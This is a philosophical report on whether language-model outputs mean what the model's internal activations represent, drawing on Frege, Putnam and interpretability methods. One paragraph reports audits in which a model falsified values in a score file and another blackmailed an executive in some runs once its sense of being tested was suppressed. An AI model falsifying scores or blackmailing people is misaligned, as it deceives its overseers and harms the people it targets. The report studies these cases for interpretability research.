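# Output Meaning and Internal Representation in Language Models

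## Words, internal states and what they represent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A sentence such as "The water is cold" has a public meaning, in that anyone who knows English can work out what would make it true. The model produces the sentence by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers routinely describe as also representing things, such as a city, the grammatical number of a noun, or a rhyme for the end of a line. In this report, a sentence's *output meaning* is what it means in the public language, and the *content* of the activations is what they represent. Are output meaning and content the same, and can someone find out what a model represents just by reading its words?

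The relation between output meaning and internal content matters most to interpretability research. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes interpretability as the effort to explain what AI systems do in terms that humans can understand, and its "mechanistic" branch as the one that does so through the systems' internal mechanisms. In much of this work, a researcher finds a pattern of activations and labels it with an English word or sentence, which readers take to describe what the pattern represents. This procedure is sound, at least in principle, if the meaning of a model's outputs coincides with the content of its internal states. If the two differ, a label that makes sense in English may still misdescribe the model.

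### One sentence from input to output

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

A language model splits the input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, in proportion to their relevance, and other components process the result further. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability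 of a token given all the tokens before it. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vectors that the layers pass along are called activations, and an *internal state* is a pattern in them.

That text doesn't mention Texas. A person would probably first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does the same. They built a stand-in for the model from components that are easier to interpret than its own neurons, looked at which components were active on this prompt, and sorted them into groups with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then tested the labels on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, "say a capital" changed little, and the model named other state capitals.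 When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the corresponding "California" group, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the route through Texas, and the method gave its developers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The completed sentence identifies Texas only by description, as "the state containing Dallas", and the internal state's label, "Texas", was chosen by people. Even if the account of this prompt is right, the swap shows only that the internal state affects the output as we would expect a representation of Texas to. An internal state that represented the word "Texas", or "the state whose capital is Austin", might have the same effect on this prompt.

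### The state and what it represents

Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. On a road map, the vehicle is a line of ink a few centimetres long, which represents an asphalt road that runs for hundreds of kilometres. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour, and its content as its meaning.

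Written numerals show that a vehicle and its content can vary independently. The marks "2", "II" and "two" look different but all stand for the number two. The mark "11" stands for eleven in decimal notation and three in binary, so the same vehicle can have different content in different systems of notation.

The distinction between vehicle and content also applies to activations. The layer in which a pattern occurs, its strength, and its effects on later layers are properties of the vehicle. If the pattern represents Texas, that is a fact about its content. The vector itself doesn't have the properties of Texas, such as a coastline.

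The field's vocabulary does not clearly separate internal states from what they represent. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces how interpretability papers use the word "feature". In a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are mostly parts of a network, connected to one another by weights. In a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, they are mostly things in the input, like the colour red or a dog's snout. Both papers occasionally use the word in the other sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the one word covers two research programmes. One concerns what contents models learn to represent, for instance whether they represent causal facts about real things or only the way words are distributed in text. The other concerns whether the vehicles of those contents are single neurons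 or directions in the space of activations, and how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a fact. A complete answer about vehicles can leave the question about contents unanswered.

Millière and Buckner note that engineers often apply the term "representation" to any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input, whereas philosophers usually require more, including the possibility of error. A map, for example, can put a town in the wrong place.

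### Three things the identity could mean

The meaning of a sentence is distinct from the internal state of the model that writes it. If the claim that output meaning *is* internal representation equates them, it confuses a vehicle (the state) with its content (what the state represents). Identical things share all their properties, but a pattern of activations occurs at a particular layer and lasts for a fraction of a second, while the meaning of "Austin is the capital of Texas" does neither. Two models with different numbers of layers and a schoolchild can all write that sentence with the same meaning, even though their internal states differ.

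A more careful claim is that the meaning is the *content* of the state. In the usual framework, which Chalmers sets out, a sentence expresses a proposition, which is true or false, and beliefs and desires also have propositions as their objects. A sentence and an internal state could then share a proposition, just as an English and a Welsh road sign can give the same warning. How strong this claim is depends on what propositions are. Some philosophers take a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, those in which the sentence is true. On that view "2 + 2 = 4" and "17 is a prime number" express the same proposition, since both are true in every possible world, and matching sentences to states is comparatively easy. Others take propositions to be structures built from concepts. The match then has to hold concept by concept, and it matters whether the internal state in the Dallas example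 represents Texas as Texas or as the US state containing Dallas.

The remaining possibility is that the internal state *fixes* the meaning, so that the meaning cannot differ unless the state does. The radius of a circle fixes its area in this sense, though the area is not the radius. Philosophers have long debated the parallel question about thought. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, frames it as whether properties such as thinking that water quenches thirst *supervene* on properties intrinsic to the thinker, that is, whether thinkers who are alike on the inside must be alike in what they think. Internalists say yes and externalists say no. In a 2009 survey she cites, a bare majority of philosophers sided with the externalists. Externalism of this kind concerns only content, and the vehicles can stay wholly inside the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia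 of Philosophy's entry *Externalism About the Mind* treats as a separate doctrine the idea that vehicles also extend beyond the body.

The claim about content could be true even if the claim about dependence were false. Meaning and content could be identical because both depended on the same surroundings, in which case the internal state alone would fix neither. Experiments also bear on the two claims differently. Swapping "Texas" for "California" changes which sentence the model produces, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal state could fix that sentence's meaning without English and its speakers.

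### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Most of the evidence about what internal states represent comes from three tools. One is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. Researchers take many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe then succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about number, though the model may not use it.

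To find out whether a model uses the information in an internal state, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change that state, keep everything else the same if they can, and observe how the output changes. Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If it switches to "is" after researchers erase the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it was using that information. The swap of Texas for California was also an intervention.

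Researchers must decide in advance what to train a probe to find, but they don't need to do this for a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to reproduce the activation vectors it takes as input, with only a few units in its middle layer allowed to be active at once. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder made for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, which had 34 million such units, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, it constantly brought up the bridge.

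*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder's units get their English labels afterwards, when someone inspects them. In Chalmers's example, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. It is also unclear whether the labels give the units' content. Other bridges can activate the Golden Gate unit, for example. A unit labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters its user, but Chalmers observes that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the label may describe the model's behaviour correctly without giving the content of any internal state.

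### Putting words to states

Newer methods translate activations into English more directly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the J-lens. For every word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's model Claude, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word at some later point. Applying the lens to the activations at a given moment produces a list of words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

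Other methods produce whole sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of activation *verbalizers*, language models trained to turn another model's activation into a description in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of models in which one writes a description of an activation and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but warns that the text can be wrong. In one case, a description wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the input. The technical paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, notes that the reconstruction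 objective does not require a description to be readable or to be related in meaning to the activation's content, although it reports that descriptions became more informative during training.

*Direct mapping* is the practice of pairing a model's words with its internal states and treating the words as giving the states' content, whether the words are the model's ordinary output, a list from the J-lens or a verbalizer's description. The J-lens selects a pattern because it promotes the word "spider", so the pattern is tied to the word by construction. Direct mapping adds the claim that the pattern represents spiders rather than the word "spider". The switch to 6 legs gives this claim some support, since the change carried over to a fact about ants, but a model that had learned only which words go with "ant" might have made the same switch. Chalmers calls it tricky whether the attitudes of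 language models are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks that such models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

### Content and attitude

Suppose a readout contained "kill" and "humans". Chalmers uses this pair to show that a list of concepts is less than a proposition, because both concepts occur in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". Even the right proposition would leave out the model's attitude to it, which matters a great deal. The model might have killing humans as a goal. It might believe that someone else has this goal, as when it summarises a film whose villain wants humanity dead (strictly, the content of that belief is the longer proposition that the villain wants to kill humans). Or it might only suppose that humans are killed, to work out what would follow.

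Philosophers call a system's relation to a content an *attitude*. Believing, wanting, intending and supposing are attitudes, and so is credence, which is belief by degrees. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. In Chalmers's example, a system may believe that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, or it may have such refusals as its goal. The difference would matter to a regulator. Some accounts place at least part of this difference in the content rather than the attitude. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* entry describes a common distinction between indicative content, which informs, and imperative content. Under that distinction, a belief and a goal have different kinds of content.

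In two of Anthropic's tests, the J-lens returned a word without indicating the model's attitude, so the word alone could not distinguish a plan from the recognition of an opportunity or a type of act. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared in the readout while the model typed falsified values into a score file. Anthropic takes this to reveal the model's intentions, which may be right, but much of the evidence for that comes from the falsified file. In a different test, "blackmail" appeared while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an executive's affair. The model blackmailed him only in some runs where the researchers had suppressed the patterns linked to its suspicion that the scene was staged.

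### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a concrete goal for interpretability that needs both attitudes and contents. A thought logging system would take the computational facts about a model, perhaps with facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. His toy log for a chess-playing system starts with the goal "I win this game of chess", followed by a judgement, at credence 0.8, "If I move Qf8, I will win". The next two lines contain the same sentence, "I move Qf8", first as a goal and then as an action. A complete log may be impossible, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests listing only attitudes that are currently active or otherwise significant.

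He takes the form of an entry from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's format includes the attitude, its degree, the time, and the proposition that a certain sentence, in Karl's language or ours, expresses in a certain context.

The sentence in that last place picks out the content of Karl's internal state by expressing the same proposition, not by naming the state, and Karl need never have uttered it. Each line of such a log therefore assumes that the public meaning of some sentence is exactly the content of the state, and a log would make this assumption thousands of times.

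The assumption fails if no such sentence exists. Chalmers allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and suggests that a log might need new notation for them. He also mentions representations that work like maps, such as a mouse's representation of the places around it, which can be accurate or inaccurate without having the structure of a sentence. Even when a suitable sentence exists, its meaning can vary with context. The "I" in the chess log has to refer to the chess player, although a different program writes the log, and a reader who takes "the water is cold" to be about the water around her may get the wrong proposition. An engineer could still learn of a dangerous goal from a log whose sentences fit only roughly, if she knew how far to rely on them.

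Three views differ on how the meaning of a system's output relates to the content of its internal states. On the Fregean view, named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, a sentence expresses a thought, and a thinker who believes what the sentence expresses has that same thought as the content of her belief, so output meaning and internal content are the same. On the Twin Earth view, named after Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where a liquid otherwise just like water has a different chemical composition, two systems in the same internal state can mean different things by the same word, so the word's meaning goes beyond anything the state represents by itself. The third view applies externalism to both words and internal states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines externalism as the position that contents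 depend constitutively on things in the external world. On this third view, meaning and content may coincide after all, though nobody could establish this from the activations alone.

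## The Fregean view: a sentence means the thought it expresses

The ancient Greeks called the bright light in the west after sunset Hesperus and the one in the east before sunrise Phosphorus, and at first took them to be two bodies. Both are the planet Venus. Someone can therefore learn some astronomy from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" but learns nothing from "Hesperus is Hesperus". Frege began *On Sense and Reference* (1892) with a puzzle of this kind. If the meaning of a name were just the object it stands for, both sentences would mean the same, since each relates Venus to itself, and it would be hard to explain why only one of them is informative.

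Frege's explanation is that a name has a *sense* as well as a *reference*. The reference is the object, and the sense is the way the name presents it. In his example from geometry, lines a, b and c join the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. "The point where a and b cross" and "the point where b and c cross" refer to the same point, but they describe different ways of finding it, and it takes a proof to show that both lead there. One object can have many senses, though each sense presents at most one object.

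A whole declarative sentence also has a sense, which Frege called a *thought*. Two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could accept one and reject the other. By this test, "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" express different thoughts, even though both are true and about Venus.

Thoughts are also what people believe. Suppose Anna learned the two names separately and expects to see Hesperus tonight. "Anna believes that Hesperus will appear tonight" is true, while "Anna believes that Phosphorus will appear tonight" may be false. Frege proposed that words in a "that"-clause stand for their usual senses instead of their usual references. The clause then refers to a thought, which is both what Anna believes and what she would express by saying "Hesperus will appear tonight".

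### Thoughts are not in the head

Frege used "thought" for something that different people can share, rather than something private to one mind. He compared this to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image the lens casts inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to what Frege called an *idea*, meaning a mental picture or experience. The image in the telescope is one-sided because it depends on where the telescope stands, but other people can look at it too, whereas only the observer can use the retinal image.

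Two people who think that Hesperus is bright may have different mental pictures and brain processes, yet they think the same thing. Frege located meaning in the content, not in the vehicle. He also held that thoughts exist whether or not anybody thinks them, but his account of sentences and beliefs doesn't depend on that.

### From Frege to direct mapping

If what a sentence means is also what a believer believes, it is tempting to conclude that a model's sentences tell us what its internal states represent. The argument needs three premises:

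1. A sentence means the thought it expresses.
2. When a system produces the sentence, that thought is the content of the internal state that produced it.
3. Each content has its own internal state, which researchers can find.

Given these premises, a researcher who finds the internal state that causes a model to write "Austin is the capital of Texas" can use that sentence to label the state's content. If the state recurs when the model is writing about something else, she can conclude that the model is representing the same thing again. Only the first premise is Frege's. He wrote about what sentences express and what people believe, but he had no theory of which state of a speaker causes her to speak.

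### Different senses for one name

Frege noticed that a sentence may express different thoughts for different speakers, which makes it hard to talk about *the* thought it expresses. In a footnote to the 1892 essay, he observed that people may attach different senses to "Aristotle". One speaker might think of him as the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great, and another as the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. "Aristotle was born in Stagira" could tell the first speaker something new, but for the second that fact is already part of the name's sense. In *The Thought* (1918), Frege imagined two men who know a Dr Gustav Lauben through different facts, and concluded that, as far as this name goes, they don't speak the same language.

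Frege replied in the footnote that everyday language can tolerate such variation as long as the reference stays the same, though the language of a rigorous science should not. That is good enough for conversation, since the two speakers can look up where Aristotle was born and agree on the answer. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a particular system represents, because what varies is exactly what she is trying to find out.

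A better reply distinguishes what speakers must know to use a language from what each of them adds. The lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense* quote Frege's remark that everyone who knows the language grasps the sense of a name. On this reading, the sense of "Aristotle" is whatever a competent speaker has to know, and anything more is her own information about the man. Output meaning is then shared among speakers but includes little, and the internal state behind a sentence usually contains more than the sentence expresses, so a label taken from the sentence would be correct but incomplete.

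The drawback is that a shared sense may include too little to identify one object. If competence with "Aristotle" requires only knowing that he was a Greek philosopher, the same description fits Plato. (Some philosophers avoid this problem by holding that certain senses exist only because of the object they present, which moves them towards the third view introduced above.) There is also no reason to expect that what a language model adds to the shared sense will resemble what any one speaker adds, because the model learned the name from many writers who knew different things about Aristotle.

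### Sincerity and competence

When someone puts a hand in a lake and says "the water is cold", we normally infer that she believes what her sentence means. This inference assumes that she is sincere and that she understands her words, and these assumptions fail in different ways.

A liar who says "I was at home" doesn't believe it, but she has that thought in mind, or she couldn't have chosen the sentence. Insincerity changes the speaker's attitude toward the content and can leave the content itself unchanged. So premise 2 may hold even when a system lies if researchers only want to know which contents it is representing, but it fails if they want to know what the system believes.

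It is hard to tell whether a language model's sentence expresses the model's own belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user describes a medieval observatory and the model writes "Hesperus circles the Earth", the model's internal state may represent only that somebody else holds this view.

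Lack of competence is a more serious problem, because then the thought may be missing altogether. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes Sita, who overhears someone say "A bat is stuck in the window" and has no idea whether the speaker meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Later she reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The original speaker's intention gives her report a definite meaning, but Sita may not know what it is. Her internal state lacks the distinction between animals and sports equipment that is part of the sentence's meaning. A model that reproduces a phrase from its training text without the distinctions behind it would be in the same position.

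Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that such borrowing is rare with ambiguous words, and that a speaker's own intentions usually settle what she has said. In another of their cases, Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If they are right, her words meant what she had in mind, even though the most natural interpretation was different, which is good evidence for premise 2 as applied to people. They deny that language models have intentions of the right kind and conclude that model outputs have no meaning at all. If so, there is no output meaning to compare with the content of an internal state.

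### Meaning as conceptual role

Frege said little about what in a person makes her grasp one sense rather than another. *Conceptual role semantics* addresses this question. On this theory, the content of a state depends on its relations to the system's other states: which states lead to it, which states it leads to, and how it combines with others. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense for Anna because the first leads her to think of evenings and the western sky, and the second of mornings and the eastern sky. This version of the Fregean view gives sense a basis inside the system, but senses need not be private, since two systems can have states that play the same role.

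Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to models trained on text. They answer critics who argue that such models can't mean anything because nothing connects their words to objects. One of their examples is the postage stamp, which is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that are only a code on a screen, so our concept can't come from surveying the stamps we have seen. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the meaning of "stamp" depended on the meaning of "payment". In their view, a model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters to get them delivered has acquired part of the concept's role.

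Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such roles because people with the concepts wrote it. They point to a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours lie close to which others). They also point to work in which researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages, without a list of matching words, well enough to translate between them. They don't claim that models capture everything about meaning, and they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. Putnam's Twin Earth is an objection to any theory on which the inside of the system determines reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the appeal to conceptual roles.

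Piantadosi and Hill's discussion of intention bears on premise 2. They argue that these models turn internal states into language, so a model's utterances carry the intended meaning that corresponds to the roles of its states. In their view, this separates models from parrots, since models have rich internal states that cause what they write. But it doesn't follow that each sentence comes from a single state with the same content as the sentence. In the Dallas example, several groups of components acting together along two routes produced "Austin".

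Conceptual role semantics also makes the researcher's job harder. Piantadosi and Hill insist that a researcher can determine what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. A symbol means AND, for instance, only if it combines with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE in the right way. So a researcher can't tell what a state means from that state alone. If she labels a unit "and" because it is active near that word, she still has to check how it affects the states around it.

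Taken strictly, the theory would also make exact matches very rare. If a reader and a model differ on anything to do with stamps, their concepts of a stamp have slightly different roles. Piantadosi and Hill accept that meaning comes in degrees. People had a meaningful concept of water before chemistry, and learning that water is H₂O enriched it. I think their view is sensible, but it makes direct mapping approximate, so a researcher has to say which of the relations suggested by an English label hold in the model.

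### Two states labelled "Venus"

Suppose a model has one internal state for Hesperus and another for Phosphorus. A researcher collects passages on which each state is active, notices that they all concern the planet Venus, and labels both states "Venus", which correctly identifies their reference.

Now she asks the model whether Hesperus is visible before dawn, and it says no. She asks the same about Phosphorus, and it says yes. The answers make sense if the two names have different senses, because the model connects Hesperus with evenings and Phosphorus with mornings, and it hasn't connected the names with each other. Her labels don't distinguish the senses, so according to them the model has represented the same planet twice and contradicted itself. If she later trained the model on the fact that Hesperus is Phosphorus and used her labels to log what it learned, she would write "Venus is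 Venus".

She could find the mistake with an intervention, replacing the model's "Hesperus" state with its "Phosphorus" state while the model answers the question about Hesperus. If both states have the content that the shared label suggests, the swap should make no difference. If the answer changes from no to yes, the label omits something the model uses. "Venus as seen in the evening" and "Venus as seen in the morning" would be better labels.

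A label can also be too specific. If a model has a single state for Venus, whichever name it reads, labelling that state "Hesperus" attributes to the model a way of thinking about the planet that it doesn't have. A coarser label that identifies only the planet is sometimes enough, for example when someone wants to know whether a model is processing anything about Venus. The distinction it leaves out matters when someone wants to explain or predict what the model will say about Venus under a given name.

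### Asking the same question in different words

Whether real models draw the same distinctions as Fregean senses is an empirical question. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) studied it in a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by examining its outputs. They asked the model questions in English, had it paraphrase the questions or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and compared its answers to the two versions. Because the model wrote the second version, the two should be equivalent by its own standards.

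Consistency here is separate from accuracy. A model that wrongly names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German counts as consistent. Since GPT-3.5 chooses its words with some randomness, Ohmer and colleagues also asked the identical English question twice, to see how often the answers agreed when nothing had changed. These are some of their figures, as percentages of answers that agreed:

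| Task | Same English question twice | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of a company's headquarters | 97.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| Year of a writer's birth | 87.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| Olympic downhill medallists | 88.9 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| Whether one sentence entails another | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 82.8 |

The model placed one company in Fort Worth when it read the original question and in Dallas when it read its own paraphrase. Differences in accuracy don't explain these results. On the downhill medals, the model was right 37.6% of the time in the original English and 31.6% in the paraphrase, so the answers could have agreed in up to 94% of cases.

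Bad translation doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Native speakers judged the translated questions and instructions largely correct, and translation quality was only weakly related to whether the answers agreed. On the entailment task, much of the disagreement came from the instructions. When only the instructions were in German, 57.9% of answers agreed with the original, compared with 88.5% when only the sentences were in German.

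Ohmer and colleagues also found that the model was more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. They suggest that it had learned many of the right answers separately in each form. It also tended to do better when the language of the question suited the topic. When asked in Dutch about Dutch writers, for example, it was almost four percentage points more accurate than its average for those writers across all the languages.

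This counts against the idea that every wording of a question leads GPT-3.5 to the same content and the same answer. But the experiments compared only answers, so the evidence about internal states is indirect. Two wordings could have led to the same state and still produced different answers afterwards.

Ohmer and colleagues admit that they use "sense" loosely. A good translation usually keeps the sense of a sentence, whereas "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different senses. This makes the inconsistencies worse from a Fregean point of view. Anna can reasonably give different answers about Hesperus and Phosphorus, but if she spoke English and German equally well, we wouldn't expect her to say that a company is in Cologne in one language and in Frankfurt in the other. The model's answers sometimes depended on differences in wording that don't change the thought expressed.

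Even perfect consistency would have been limited evidence of shared content, since, as Ohmer and colleagues note, a model could master each form independently. The model they tested is more than three years old, and newer ones may well do better. But fluent answers in two languages still don't by themselves establish that the content is shared.

### Changing only the name

Paraphrases and translations change many things at once, but a closer test of Frege's case would change only the name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset built to do this. It finds several names for one thing using Wikipedia's redirects, which send someone who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. The correct answer and the rest of the question stay fixed, so neither can explain why a model answers correctly under one name and not another.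 But some of these pairs differ much less in sense than "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do, since "NYT" is little more than an abbreviation.

The choice of name may not always matter much. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found no significant effect from how its prompts named the subject, and concluded that the fluency of the whole prompt mattered more. It compared only a few prompt wordings, because trying every name for every subject would have taken too much computation.

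In knowledge editing experiments, researchers change a model so that it gives a new answer to a question, then check which of its other answers change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) includes a test called subject aliasing. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson, the same man. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the same test and describes a harder one, in which the question identifies Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records.

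*SUIT* (2025) reports both tests on 100 edits with three editing methods. On the alias test, where a fact is entered under one name and the question uses another name for the same person, AlphaEdit and SUIT itself scored 1.000, and MEMIT, an older method, scored 0.131. On questions that describe the person instead, like the Paisley Park one, all three scored 0.000.

This result closely resembles Frege's puzzle, but there are other possible explanations. "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the word "Prince", so the edit could have carried over through the shared word. The question about the record label requires an extra step of reasoning, where the model may have failed. MEMIT also did poorly at preserving other facts, so its low score on aliases may reflect general damage to the model. Because the result depends heavily on the editing method, it doesn't show on its own whether the model had one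 state for Prince or several.

### What counts as one state

Premise 3 requires a one-to-one correspondence between contents and states, not just a difference between names, and there is some evidence against such a correspondence. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) argues that facts stored in similar parts of a model's parameters respond together to an edit, even when they are logically unrelated or contradict each other. It also describes edits that fail to carry over to another language. Parameters are not activations, so this doesn't settle how the model represents a fact while it is running, but it suggests that a model need not store each fact separately.

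Some of a model's beliefs may not correspond to any particular internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* contrasts two accounts of belief. Under the first, a believer must have some internal structure that reflects the proposition, such as a sentence in an internal language. Under the second, which the paper adopts, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. By that standard, a model could believe that Hesperus is a planet even if nothing inside it corresponds to that sentence in particular.

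Even where there are states to find, we still have to decide when two patterns of activations count as the same state. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that these models represent a word differently depending on its context, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". That difference corresponds to a difference in meaning, but the vector for "Hesperus" also varies from one sentence to the next, and most of that variation presumably has nothing to do with its sense.

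*A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) shows that grouping a model's outputs by meaning can depend on the distance threshold used. A model continued the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset" in four ways, two about a financial bank and two about a riverbank. A second model turned each continuation into a vector, and Poernomo measured the distances between the vectors. Linking any two continuations no more than 0.60 apart gave two groups, which matched the two meanings of "bank". At a threshold of 0.40 all four were separate, and at 0.70 they formed a single group.

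These are four pieces of output from a self-described pilot, and the vectors came from a different model, so they show nothing about GPT-3.5's internal states. The problem is general, though. Poernomo also says of Hesperus and Phosphorus that a coarse instrument can merge them and a finer one can separate them without either instrument being faulty. A researcher could choose her threshold by the model's behavior, counting two patterns as different when swapping one for the other changes the model's answers. But a swap can also change an answer because the patterns encode different spellings or grammar. To decide that two states differ in sense, she already needs some idea of what they represent.

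## The Twin Earth view: same internal state, different meaning

Hilary Putnam argued that two people can be alike on the inside in every respect and still use the same word for different things. If he is right, two systems can be in the same internal state and produce the same sentence, yet mean different things by it. Researchers therefore couldn't establish that two systems mean the same thing just by matching their internal states, even if they could tell exactly when two patterns of activations count as the same state.

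### Two assumptions about meaning

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, attacked a pair of assumptions that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found in Frege and in later philosophers who followed him:

1. Knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
2. The meaning of a word determines its *extension*, the set of things the word is true of.

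The extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. As with sense and reference, words that differ in meaning can have the same extension, but words with the same meaning must be true of the same things.

Frege held that senses exist outside anyone's mind, so assumption 1 applies to him only as a claim about *grasping* a sense, which requires a person to be in some state. That state must also be *narrow*, meaning that someone could be in it regardless of what else existed. Jealousy, as we ordinarily understand it, is not narrow, because Tom can't be jealous of Ben unless Ben exists.

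If the psychological state determines the meaning, and the meaning determines the extension, then the state determines the extension. To refute this conclusion, Putnam needed only one pair of speakers in the same narrow psychological state for whom the same word had different extensions.

### Water in 1750

Twin Earth is an imaginary planet almost exactly like ours, where some inhabitants speak English and each of us may have a double. The liquid they call "water" is a different compound from H₂O, with a long and complicated formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. It falls as rain, fills the lakes and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water without chemistry. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

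Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have done the analysis. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and they match in appearance, feelings and silent thoughts. In Putnam's judgement, Oscar's word "water" was true of H₂O and Twin Oscar's was true of XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about fifty more years to find this out. The two men were in the same psychological state, and their word had different extensions. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that human bodies consist largely of water, so the Oscars can't be perfect duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem.)

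Putnam held that an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake, which his descendants could correct without changing what the word meant. Someone might object that "water" then applied to any liquid with the right look and taste, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam replied that a speaker who explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water" intends it to cover whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass. If the glass turns out to contain gin, she takes the explanation back. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on facts that may take a long time to discover, so speakers can misapply the word in the meantime. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) similarly attributes the difference between the planets to the word's natural history, since the stuff in that history was H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other.

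### Elms and beeches

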